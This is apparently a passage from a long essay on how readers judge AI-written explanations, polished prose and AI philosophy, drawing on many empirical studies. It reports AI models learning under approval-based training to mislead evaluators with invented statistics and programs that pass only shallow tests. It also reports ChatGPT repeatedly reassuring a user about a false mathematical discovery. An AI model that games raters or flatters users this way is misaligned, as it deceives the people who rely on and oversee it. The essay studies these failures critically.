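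From the published figures, one can calculate how often people felt helped when the answer was right and when it was wrong. When participants said that a one-sided explanation had helped, they accepted 69.3% of the answers, and 57.4% of those were right, so accepted right answers made up 39.8% of the answers in this group. Participants judged 59.6% of the answers correctly, so they must have correctly rejected another 19.8%. The remaining 10.9% were right answers that they rejected. In total, 50.7% of the answers were right (39.8% plus 10.9%), almost exactly the proportion in the whole study. The same calculation for the other groups gives this table.

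| What participants saw | Felt helped, right answers | Felt helped, wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation | 84% | 82% | 1.03 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 62% | 1.07 |
| Two-sided explanation | 76% | 69% | 1.10 |
| Reasoning trace | 62% | 51% | 1.21 |

Feeling helped by a one-sided explanation was practically no evidence that the answer was right, but people relied on the feeling anyway. When a reasoning trace seemed to help, participants accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When it didn't seem to help, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. They had answered a question about how the model reached its answer, not whether the answer was right, but apparently they found it hard to separate the two.

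### What the second side adds

One problem that everyone saw was to integrate x² cos x / (1 + eˣ) from −π/2 to π/2. R1's answer, π²/4 − 2, is right. The one-sided explanation adds the integral to its mirror image, which removes eˣ, and then works out what is left. The two-sided explanation does the same more briefly and then lists possible mistakes, such as misapplying the symmetry or finding that the integral of x sin x from 0 to π/2 is −1 instead of 1, which would make the answer π²/4 + 2.

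These are mistakes a person could make with a problem of this kind, not mistakes in the solution, and a model can produce such a list for any answer. But the reader can check some of them. For example, x sin x is never negative between 0 and π/2, so its integral over that interval can't be −1. Someone who remembers only that the integral of a non-negative function can't be negative can rule out this objection, though she couldn't have solved the problem. A reader who remembers less will see only that there are objections, and may become more doubtful of both right and wrong answers.

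How much explanations helped also depended on what participants thought they knew. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| What participants saw | Said they knew the answer | Thought they might solve it with more time | Said they couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
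| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who didn't know the answer judged more accurately with every kind of explanation than without one. People who said they knew the answer were most accurate with no explanation and least accurate with a two-sided explanation. The first column is probably based on few judgments, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but another experiment had similar results.

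In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) used two sets of commonsense questions, each with 50 right and 50 wrong answers. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is the bedroom. GPT-4o wrote a short argument for each answer and another against it. Its argument against the bedroom was that people in many households share bedrooms, so it might not be private. Online participants saw one or both arguments and rated how plausible the answer was from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

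| Arguments shown | Social situations: right | Social situations: wrong | Gap | General knowledge: right | General knowledge: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 1.77 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 0.87 | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 0.97 | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

Reading an argument for an answer made wrong answers seem more plausible and right ones less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read an argument for something obvious infer that it is less certain than they thought. Reading both arguments also narrowed the gap in plausibility between right and wrong answers. So two-sided explanations seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones on exam problems but hindered them on common-sense questions.

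The most likely reason is that people already knew most of the common-sense answers. Someone who knows where people listen to the radio gains little from an argument for the right answer, but an argument for a wrong one could still mislead them. The comparison is limited, though, because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, and the change in ratings after arguments for the answer wasn't quite significant for social situations (p = .069). The right answers also still scored higher in every row, so the narrower gap doesn't mean that people would choose the wrong ones.

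An objection may mislead a reader of philosophy on one question and help her on another. She can judge about as well as anyone whether a man in a locked room is responsible for staying there, and an objection could lead her to give up a sound judgment. But she may not be able to tell on her own whether a long argument about responsibility has a gap, and an objection might help her find one.

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to evaluate rather than as accounts of how the model reached its answer. For example, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. The doctor can use medical training and the patient's test results to judge the arguments. A reader with less knowledge and evidence depends on the model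 to raise the important objections, and the two-sided format doesn't ensure that it will.

### Length and expressed confidence

An explanation can affect belief through features unrelated to its reasoning. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read language models' answers to exam and trivia questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated how often the answers were right.

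The models had already given their answers before explaining them. In a second experiment, the researchers had them write explanations of three lengths, each in wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, although length, like the colour of type in the experiment on city names, had no effect on accuracy.

The wording of the explanations was more useful. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, and these are fairly closely related to how often the answers are right. Steyvers and colleagues found that when the wording matched these probabilities, with uncertain explanations for low-probability answers and confident ones for high-probability answers, people estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right. They also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence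 that an explanation can help readers detect errors, although the models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, are all now old.

The improvement came from information that the models' ordinary explanations had left out. Readers could benefit from it without following the reasoning, since "I am not sure" would have helped them on its own. It is hard to see how to do the same for philosophy, because researchers know that a model's probabilities are informative about trivia only from comparing them with the right answers.

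Palod and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made them rely less on wrong answers, and so did inconsistencies in the explanations. Inconsistencies help readers spot wrong answers because wrong answers are harder to defend consistently. They stop helping if the author gets better at removing them without getting better at finding the right answer.

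### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or compare a model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict these judgments. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher on those predictions.

An output can score higher by being right or by looking right. Training on raters' scores makes the errors they notice less common, but it doesn't penalize the errors they miss, and it rewards whatever makes errors harder to notice. It can therefore have the same effect as the polishing in the invented example of the 100 arguments, even if neither the model nor its developers intend to deceive anyone.

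In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with two small models. One model answered questions about passages several thousand words long, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. They could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

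The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a model of people's judgments of similar arguments and the other using a model of general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' outputs. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

| Task and training signal | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
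|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more often correct, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. Most evaluators made more errors after each kind of training, and the average increase was significant in all three cases (p = .003, .003 and .049). They used the full three minutes for the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs afterwards, so they hadn't become careless.

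Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators easily noticed. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, with subtler fallacies and more convincing invented evidence. In one example, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

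Training made the incorrect programs harder to read, with more tangled structure, so fluency doesn't explain why evaluators accepted them. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, and the incorrect programs passed those tests. This suggests that training on approval favours whatever passes the checks people actually use, which doesn't always make outputs more fluent. For a philosophical argument, those checks are often little more than whether it reads well and seems consistent.

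When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the approval signal, rather than further training in itself, caused the problem. The size of the effect they measured is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small, the evaluators had little time, and developers have since changed how they train models. But the incentive to mislead remains wherever training relies partly on the approval of people who can't recognise every error.

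Some later work suggests the same. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which found that training models to be warm and empathetic made them less reliable and more inclined to agree with users. Ajwani and colleagues use the term "adversarial helpfulness" for explanations that make wrong answers look right, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues. Palod and colleagues suspect that one-sided explanations persuade people because models are trained on approval. Their experiment can't show this, because it didn't include explanations from a model without such training.

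### How persuasive current systems are

The best evidence on newer models concerns political opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The table shows how much more each kind of persuader raised people's agreement than a chat about an unrelated topic did.

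| Persuader | Effect on agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters had chosen the positions themselves, had prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI system that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised donations by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

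The advantage seems to come from quantity. An AI system replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the system to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit reduced the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lowered people's ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100 each, roughly twice the drop in enjoyment.

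Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. With only 13 averages, these figures can't establish that claims cause persuasion or that accuracy makes no difference. But the conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, so someone checking 37 claims in that time would have about 23 seconds for each.

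Participants didn't seem to notice which claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. This is close to a likelihood ratio of 1 for the feeling of having learned something, at least among people who had no time to look anything up.

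Most of the change in opinion wore off. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The researchers had also told the systems to persuade, which people don't normally do when they ask a model to explain an argument. People who talked to an accurate model may well have ended up better informed rather than misled, and some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. Others were much less accurate, and people couldn't have told from the conversation which kind they were talking to.

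## Polished prose as a sign of quality before and after language models

Before language models, readers who couldn't tell whether a text was accurate could at least see whether someone had taken care over it. Good prose took time to write, though usually less time for people who understood their subject. Polish was therefore some evidence of good work, although it doesn't make a claim true. This argument depends on the effort writing takes, whereas Reber and Unkelbach's defence of relying on ease of processing depends on readers having met more true statements than false ones.

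### The signalling argument

Economists call a costly action that reveals a hidden quality a signal, following a 1973 article on job applicants by Michael Spence. Applied to prose, the argument goes like this:

1. Readers want good work but can't judge it quickly.
2. They can see how polished the prose is.
3. Polishing takes effort, and it takes able authors less, partly because they already know what they want to say.
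4. Readers take polished work more seriously, which every author wants.
5. This reward is worth the effort for able authors but not for most others.
6. Polished work therefore comes mostly from able authors, and readers are right to prefer it.

The third step matters most. If polishing cost everyone the same, either all authors would find it worthwhile or none would.

Suppose able authors wrote 48 of the 100 arguments in the invented example, and 16 of those are sound. Weaker authors wrote the other 52, and 4 of those are sound. Polishing an argument takes an able author 10 hours and a weaker one 40. Either would work up to 20 hours to be taken seriously.

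| Hours to polish (able, weaker) | Who polishes | Polished and sound | Polished and unsound | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 40 | Able authors | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 6, 24 | Able authors | 16 | 32 | 2 |
| 4, 16 | Everyone | 20 | 80 | 1 |
| Nearly 0, nearly 0 | Everyone | 20 | 80 | 1 |

Polished prose stops being evidence of quality once weaker authors can produce it in less than 20 hours, the most time they would spend on it. This happens well before polishing takes no time. Real authors differ in many ways, so the change would be more gradual.

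Some authors gain from this change, because polish was always partly a sign of having grown up speaking English. A philosopher who reasons well but writes in her second language might also have needed 40 hours to polish her prose, and without that work readers would have passed over her sound argument along with the unsound ones.

### Job applications

The most direct test is *Making Talk Cheap*, by the economists Galdin and Silbert (2025). It uses data on about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications on Freelancer.com from January 2021 to July 2024. Employers on this website post small tasks, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the website gave some paying members a tool that writes proposals for them.

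Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well it addressed the particular job. They removed the points for tailoring if a worker had pasted almost the same text into another application. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on a job post and her application. Before ChatGPT this averaged about a minute and a half, so even a signal that takes very little effort can be informative.

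The table compares applications from before ChatGPT with those from after March 2024. The second and fourth rows show the effect of doubling the time, calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in score when the same worker spends twice as long | +0.43 | +0.35 without the website's tool, −0.24 with it |
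| Change in the chance of a five-star result per extra point of score | +1.7 points | 0.0 points |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result when a worker spends twice as long | +3.5 points | +3.2 points |

Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better, and workers with better-tailored proposals more often finished the job with a top rating. The link between tailoring and good results shrank by 41% once Galdin and Silbert accounted for time spent, so much of tailoring's value as a predictor came from its association with effort. After ChatGPT, effort predicted good results about as well as before, but employers couldn't see effort and could no longer infer it from the proposals.

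Employers still favoured better-tailored proposals after tailoring had stopped predicting results, though less than before. They may have been slow to adjust. But results are known only for workers who were hired, and those hired despite a poor proposal may have had other strengths, which would make tailoring look less predictive than it was. The market also changed in other ways, with the average number of applications per job rising from 29 to 63.

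These results support the claim that writing that took effort indicated quality, but they are weaker evidence about polish. Before ChatGPT, employers paid more for tailored proposals, but not detectably more for proposals that did well on the general part of the score, which included clear English and a professional tone. A worker could write one good proposal and reuse it for every job. Similarly, a smooth style may be weaker evidence of an argument's quality than a careful reply to an objection that applies only to that argument.

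Galdin and Silbert also report that without signalling, employers would hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a simulation rather than observed hiring. Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from data before ChatGPT, then used it to simulate hiring without written proposals. Because the model assumes that able workers can produce a good proposal with less effort, its results estimate how much signalling mattered if the argument is right, but can't confirm the argument.

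### Scientific manuscripts

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for a similar change in more than 260,000 research manuscripts written since 2023. They built a detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, and used it to pick out papers written with AI help. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch formula, which scores longer sentences and words as more complex. They judged merit mainly by whether a preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

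Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach publication if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, and when they measured promotional language instead of complexity.

"Complex" here means harder to read, so in papers written without AI, difficult prose was the sign of merit. This fits the signalling argument if precise technical writing takes effort, but it doesn't support judging a paper by how easily it reads.

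The signalling argument predicts that the link between complex writing and merit should disappear, not reverse. It may have reversed because able authors edit the model's output. Suppose that all 100 authors in the invented example use a model that writes ornate prose. The weaker authors leave it alone, while half of the able authors, who account for half of that group's sound arguments, rewrite it more simply. Then 12 sound arguments and 64 unsound ones are ornate, and the likelihood ratio is 0.75. The detector could also contribute to the reversal, because it probably misses authors who edit AI text heavily, and these may be the more careful ones.

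Reviewers may also have recognised AI prose and disliked it. Publication and review scores depend on what reviewers thought of a paper, so the reversal could partly reflect their taste. Kusumegi and colleagues controlled for field and for the month a preprint appeared, but they say their study doesn't establish causes. Their conclusion that complex AI prose "often disguises weak scientific contributions" is plausible but goes further than the data.

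They also found that authors posted more papers after starting to use AI. In biology preprints, output rose by 89% among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 40% among authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. We would expect this difference if writing in English had been holding the first group back. The increase also gives reviewers more papers to read just as polished prose is failing as a shortcut for sorting them. Knowing which papers had AI help would not narrow the pile much if nearly all of them did, and one recent preprint is titled *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026).

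### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well experts can judge research from a written proposal, without the finished work that peer reviewers see. In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas about language models from human researchers and from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of these ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying each one out and wrote a short paper on it. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

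| Average rating (1 to 10) | Human ideas: before → after | AI ideas: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas were initially rated significantly higher on every measure, but their ratings fell significantly further. Their final ratings were slightly lower, though with only 43 ideas those differences could be due to chance. Initial and final ratings were mostly only weakly related, and the AI ideas rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later.

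The study doesn't test whether the proposals' style affected their ratings. Si and colleagues attribute much of the drop to papers giving reviewers more to evaluate. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work, whereas reviewers of a paper could look at the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and weak experiments.

One AI-generated proposal shows how signalling can fail in content as well as in prose. It included a plan for native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, which a reviewer called a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer of the paper then criticised the lack of human ratings. A human researcher who proposes such a study normally expects to have to run it, whereas a language model can add one to a proposal without taking on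 that work. Human ratings were replaced in this way for six AI ideas and no human ones, but leaving those six out didn't change the main results.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and newer ones may propose better ideas. It would still be hard to judge an idea from its description.

### Smoother text that is no better

According to the signalling argument, readers go wrong by continuing to trust polished prose after it has become easy to produce. Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a similar situation in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, using abstracts of published computer science papers. About 300 people with a background in the subject edited either the original abstract or one that GPT-4o had written from the same paper, and they earned a bonus if reviewers accepted the result. In the part of the experiment relevant here, nobody told participants who had written the abstract.

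Editors rated the AI abstracts as more readable than the human ones (73 against 68 out of 100) and were more confident about their edited versions of them, by 2.34 points on a scale from 0 to 50. But reviewers accepted 71% of the abstracts that had started as AI text and 73% of those that had started as human text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Readability seems to explain about half of the extra confidence, but this depends on which analysis one trusts. When Hazra and colleagues accounted for readability, the effect of AI authorship fell from 2.34 to 1.25 and was no longer significant. Each extra point of readability went with 0.22 points of confidence, so a five-point difference should add about 1.1, which is close to the size of that drop. When they also accounted for gender and education, the effect was 2.24 and significant again.

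The editors expressed confidence in their own revised abstracts, and reviewers judged whether an abstract did justice to the research, not whether the research was right. The experiment therefore shows only that text can read better and inspire more confidence without others judging it to be better. It also makes "polish" harder to define, because AI text scored as harder to read on the Flesch formula in Kusumegi and colleagues' data, but these editors found it easier to read. The reason may be that long words don't slow down readers who expect them.

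Polishing can also remove information that a reader needs. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 calls to the model Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous output and an instruction to share the important parts. One text, a short news story about a plan to renovate libraries, contained 26 details such as names, figures, quotations and expressions of doubt. On average, only 8.8 remained, and most of the losses came in the first 20 calls. The chains tended to keep names and places but lose evidence and qualifications.

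Hedged and assertive texts both drifted towards moderate confidence as they were relayed. People found the relayed versions more credible and polished than the originals, but remembered fewer facts and noticed less balance between viewpoints. Steyvers and colleagues found that wording that matched a model's uncertainty helped people judge its answers. If every text ends up sounding moderately confident, readers can no longer use tone to tell well-supported claims from weak ones. They also can't consider the warning from the story's councilman that the budget was likely to increase if the version they read omits it.

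### Discounting text by AI systems

Readers might trust text less when they know that an AI system wrote it. This would help if they could lower their trust in false claims more than in true ones, but an "AI-generated" label doesn't show which are which.

In the invented example, 16 sound arguments and 64 unsound ones felt right after polishing. If an AI label makes a reader reject half of each, she accepts 8 sound arguments and 32 unsound ones. She is fooled by fewer unsound arguments, but the sound share of what she accepts is still 20%. Trusting AI text less is reasonable if it is wrong more often than other text, but that doesn't help her choose between two AI texts.

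Experiments with news headlines by Altay and Gilardi (2024) suggest that people do discount in this indiscriminate way. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think they were less accurate, even when they were true or written by a human. But Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment with health information in which labels had no significant overall effect.

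Labels also affect opinions of authors. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan read texts such as apology letters and encyclopedia entries and rate the supposed author. They then told participants that AI had produced some percentage of the text and asked them to rate the author again. Ratings of the author's trustworthiness, competence and likability generally fell, most of all for personal and social writing. They fell less among people who knew more about AI. GPT-4o had written all the texts, and the researchers had chosen the percentages, so the changes couldn't reflect any difference in quality.

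Some of this reaction is reasonable. A letter of apology is valuable partly because somebody took the trouble to write it, so the reader cares how much effort went into it. But the reader of an argument wants to know whether it is sound. The author's effort is only indirect evidence of that, and a reader who can check the steps doesn't need it.

Belief about the source can change how fluent a text seems. Hazra and colleagues told some editors that the abstract they were rating came from an AI system. Those editors rated it slightly less readable than other editors rated comparable AI abstracts without being told the source (p = .06). If this result holds up, readers who try to correct for the smoothness of AI prose can't treat how smooth it seems as fixed, because knowing the source has already changed it.

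### Showing what supports each claim

Zhang and colleagues propose asking what supports a text instead of who wrote it. Their display appears beside the text and shows, for example, that sources support all five of its claims. They tested it on 81 people, who read short passages about silk, matcha and quantum computing and rated them from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). The false passages contained made-up details such as a "Hua Dynasty" in ancient China.

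| What readers saw | True passages | False passages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 5.78 | 6.28 | −0.50 |
| "Made with AI" label | 6.70 | 5.04 | 1.66 |
| Display of support | 8.08 | 3.93 | 4.15 |

With the text alone, people couldn't tell true passages from false ones. The display made a large difference, but the researchers had set it by hand to always be right. The experiment shows that people believe a correct display, and they would probably believe an incorrect one too.

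Zhang and colleagues say the label penalizes accurate text, but people rated true passages higher with the label than without it. The comparison doesn't reliably show that the label lowered or raised ratings, because the topics differed between conditions. The only true passage shown without any label was about quantum computing, while the labelled true passages were about silk and matcha.

The automatic version of the display is far from ready. It combines a search for supporting sources with a check on whether a model contradicts itself when it answers the same question five times. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 200 answers, 41 of them false. If one true and one false answer were picked at random, it would score the true one higher about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The search for sources did no better than chance on its own (47%), partly because many sources support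 popular misconceptions. The check for contradictions reached 60%, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes every time.

A display also has to be hard to fake, or it will lose its value as a sign of quality, as polished prose has. Anyone can print "5 of 5 claims verified" beside a text, so the label is informative only if readers know who checked the claims or can check the sources themselves. Checking a source takes less time than researching the claim from scratch, which may be the proposal's most useful feature.

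An argument can also fail even when its separate claims are supported. An essay might accurately report five brain-imaging studies and conclude that nobody is responsible for anything. The display could correctly mark all five reports as verified without anyone having checked whether the conclusion follows from the studies.

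## Philosophy written by or with AI systems

A reader of AI-written philosophy has to judge its reasoning as well as its sources. Several studies of such readers have instead measured whether they can tell who wrote a text and how good it seems to them, which are easier to measure.

### Answers in Dennett's style

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports an early test that is now mainly of historical interest. Schwitzgebel and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. For each question, participants tried to pick out Dennett's answer from five, the other four being the model's. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

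Experts on Dennett picked his real answer from five options 51% of the time and readers of philosophy blogs 48%, while lay readers did little better than guessing. The experts therefore picked each of the other four answers about 12% of the time on average, so they were about four times as likely to pick an answer if Dennett had written it. That ratio is higher than the ratios for aha experiences at puzzles or for accepting a model's explanation of an exam answer, but it is about authorship. Dennett's views and turns of phrase would help an expert identify his answer without showing that the answer was right.

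On two of the ten questions, the answer that experts chose most often came from the model. The model may have argued well, or Dennett may have answered in a way that was unusual for him. The researchers call the test an indirect measure of quality. A model that argued better than Dennett, but in a different way, would have done badly on it.

### Advice from a model and from a newspaper's ethicist

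*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

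According to Scientific American, the preprint went further and claimed that language models "have in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". The ratings can't support that claim, because nobody had an independent answer to the dilemmas. A rating of "accurate" could only mean that a reader agreed or was impressed.

Writing style may explain some of these preferences. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues' *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations written by GPT-4 and by university undergraduates, without knowing which were which, and preferred GPT-4's. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference to style.

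Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, reduced this problem by showing GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. They also used only dilemmas the newspaper printed after the model's release, so GPT-4 couldn't have seen Appiah's answers in training. On a 1-to-7 scale, participants rated the model's advice 0.11 points more useful than Appiah's, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval −0.26 to 0.48).

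Meincke and colleagues' participants included MBA students and a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, who might notice flaws that other people miss. When choosing between the two pieces of advice, people recruited online chose the model's 59.6% of the time, the ethics experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%. But only eleven experts made these choices, and the reported interval for how often experts choose the model's advice includes both a third and three quarters of the time, so it is unclear whether expertise makes a difference.

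A second experiment, with 642 people recruited online, tested how much the source matters.

| What participants knew | Chose the AI system |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma, with no advice shown | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice and who wrote each | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, with the authors hidden | 53.7% |

People were much more willing to take advice from a model after reading some of it. Meincke and colleagues describe this as a response to the quality of the advice, but they define quality as how useful people find it, so we would also expect this result if the advice merely sounded good. For example, someone might ask whether to tell a friend that her husband is unfaithful. Readers could find a warm, balanced reply very useful even if it overlooked that the friend had once said she would rather not know.

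How much evidence such ratings provide depends on how readers rate flawed advice. An experimenter could take a valid argument by a model, change one premise so that the conclusion no longer follows, and give each version to half the readers. The ratio of the two acceptance rates would be a likelihood ratio. This design suits philosophy because logicians can settle whether the altered argument is valid even if nobody knows whether its conclusion is true. None of the four studies of Dennett's answers and moral advice included such a comparison.

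### Discoveries in conversation

People also come across AI philosophy in conversations they steer themselves. *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024), published on Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, takes its title from Rebecca Lowe's description of talking to OpenAI's model o1. Lowe has a PhD in philosophy and knows what good philosophical conversation is like. She found these chats more philosophical than many of her discussions with professional philosophers, and less philosophical than many others. But a person who chooses the topic and asks the follow-up questions is partly responsible for how good the conversation is.

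The New York Times described a much worse case in August 2025. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives near Toronto, asked ChatGPT about pi and then spent some 300 hours talking with it over the next three weeks. He came to believe, wrongly, that he and ChatGPT had found a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he tried to warn the authorities.

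Brooks had doubts, so he asked ChatGPT more than fifty times whether the ideas were real, and its replies reassured him. Each reassurance could end an inquiry just as it was starting, as Nguyen thinks clarity does. If a system answers "yes" whether or not the mathematics works, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, so even fifty such answers are no evidence that the mathematics works.

Brooks stopped believing in the discovery when he described his ideas to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real close to zero. But when the newspaper's reporters gave Gemini and an Anthropic model parts of the original conversation to continue, both went along with the discovery as ChatGPT had, so better judgment alone doesn't explain Gemini's answer to Brooks. Gemini seems to have helped him because he consulted it outside the original conversation, where he and ChatGPT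 were already building on the discovery.

In mathematics, such a belief can at least be checked, since someone can ask for the proof or try to break a code. If Brooks had developed a new theory of free will instead, a second chatbot might have called it implausible, but that would not have shown it was wrong, because many respectable theories of free will are implausible too.

### Whether it matters who wrote the argument

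In July 2026 Schwitzgebel gave a reason for treating a text differently when a language model has written it. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* quotes him at length. Readers have little time and can't judge every detail outside their own specialities, so they need evidence besides the argument itself about how good it is likely to be. Schwitzgebel thinks knowing that an expert chose the words provides some, because experts think better than language models and choose words that reflect distinctions they may not notice themselves making. He adds that this holds even if the model's text is exactly the same.

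The same words can deserve different degrees of trust depending on their source, because the proportion of sound arguments matters as well as the likelihood ratio. Suppose a reader expects 20% of experts' arguments on some topic to be sound, but only 5% of language models' arguments. Even if the feeling that an argument works is equally informative in both cases, she should trust the model's argument less, because she had less reason to expect it to be sound.

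Whether the lower figure is right for models is an empirical question. A commenter on Daily Nous objected that Schwitzgebel simply asserts that experts think better. The figure could also change with each new model.

Schwitzgebel has a separate argument against having a model write up one's own view and then approving the result. People tend to accept a roughly right word when they read a sentence, even if they would have searched for a better one when writing it. They also don't know everything that would have influenced their own choice. For instance, a philosopher who believes that nobody is responsible for what they could not have foreseen might approve a draft that says "could not have avoided" instead. Locke's man in the locked room, who couldn't have left but could foresee that he would stay, would then be a counterexample to a premise she never meant to defend.

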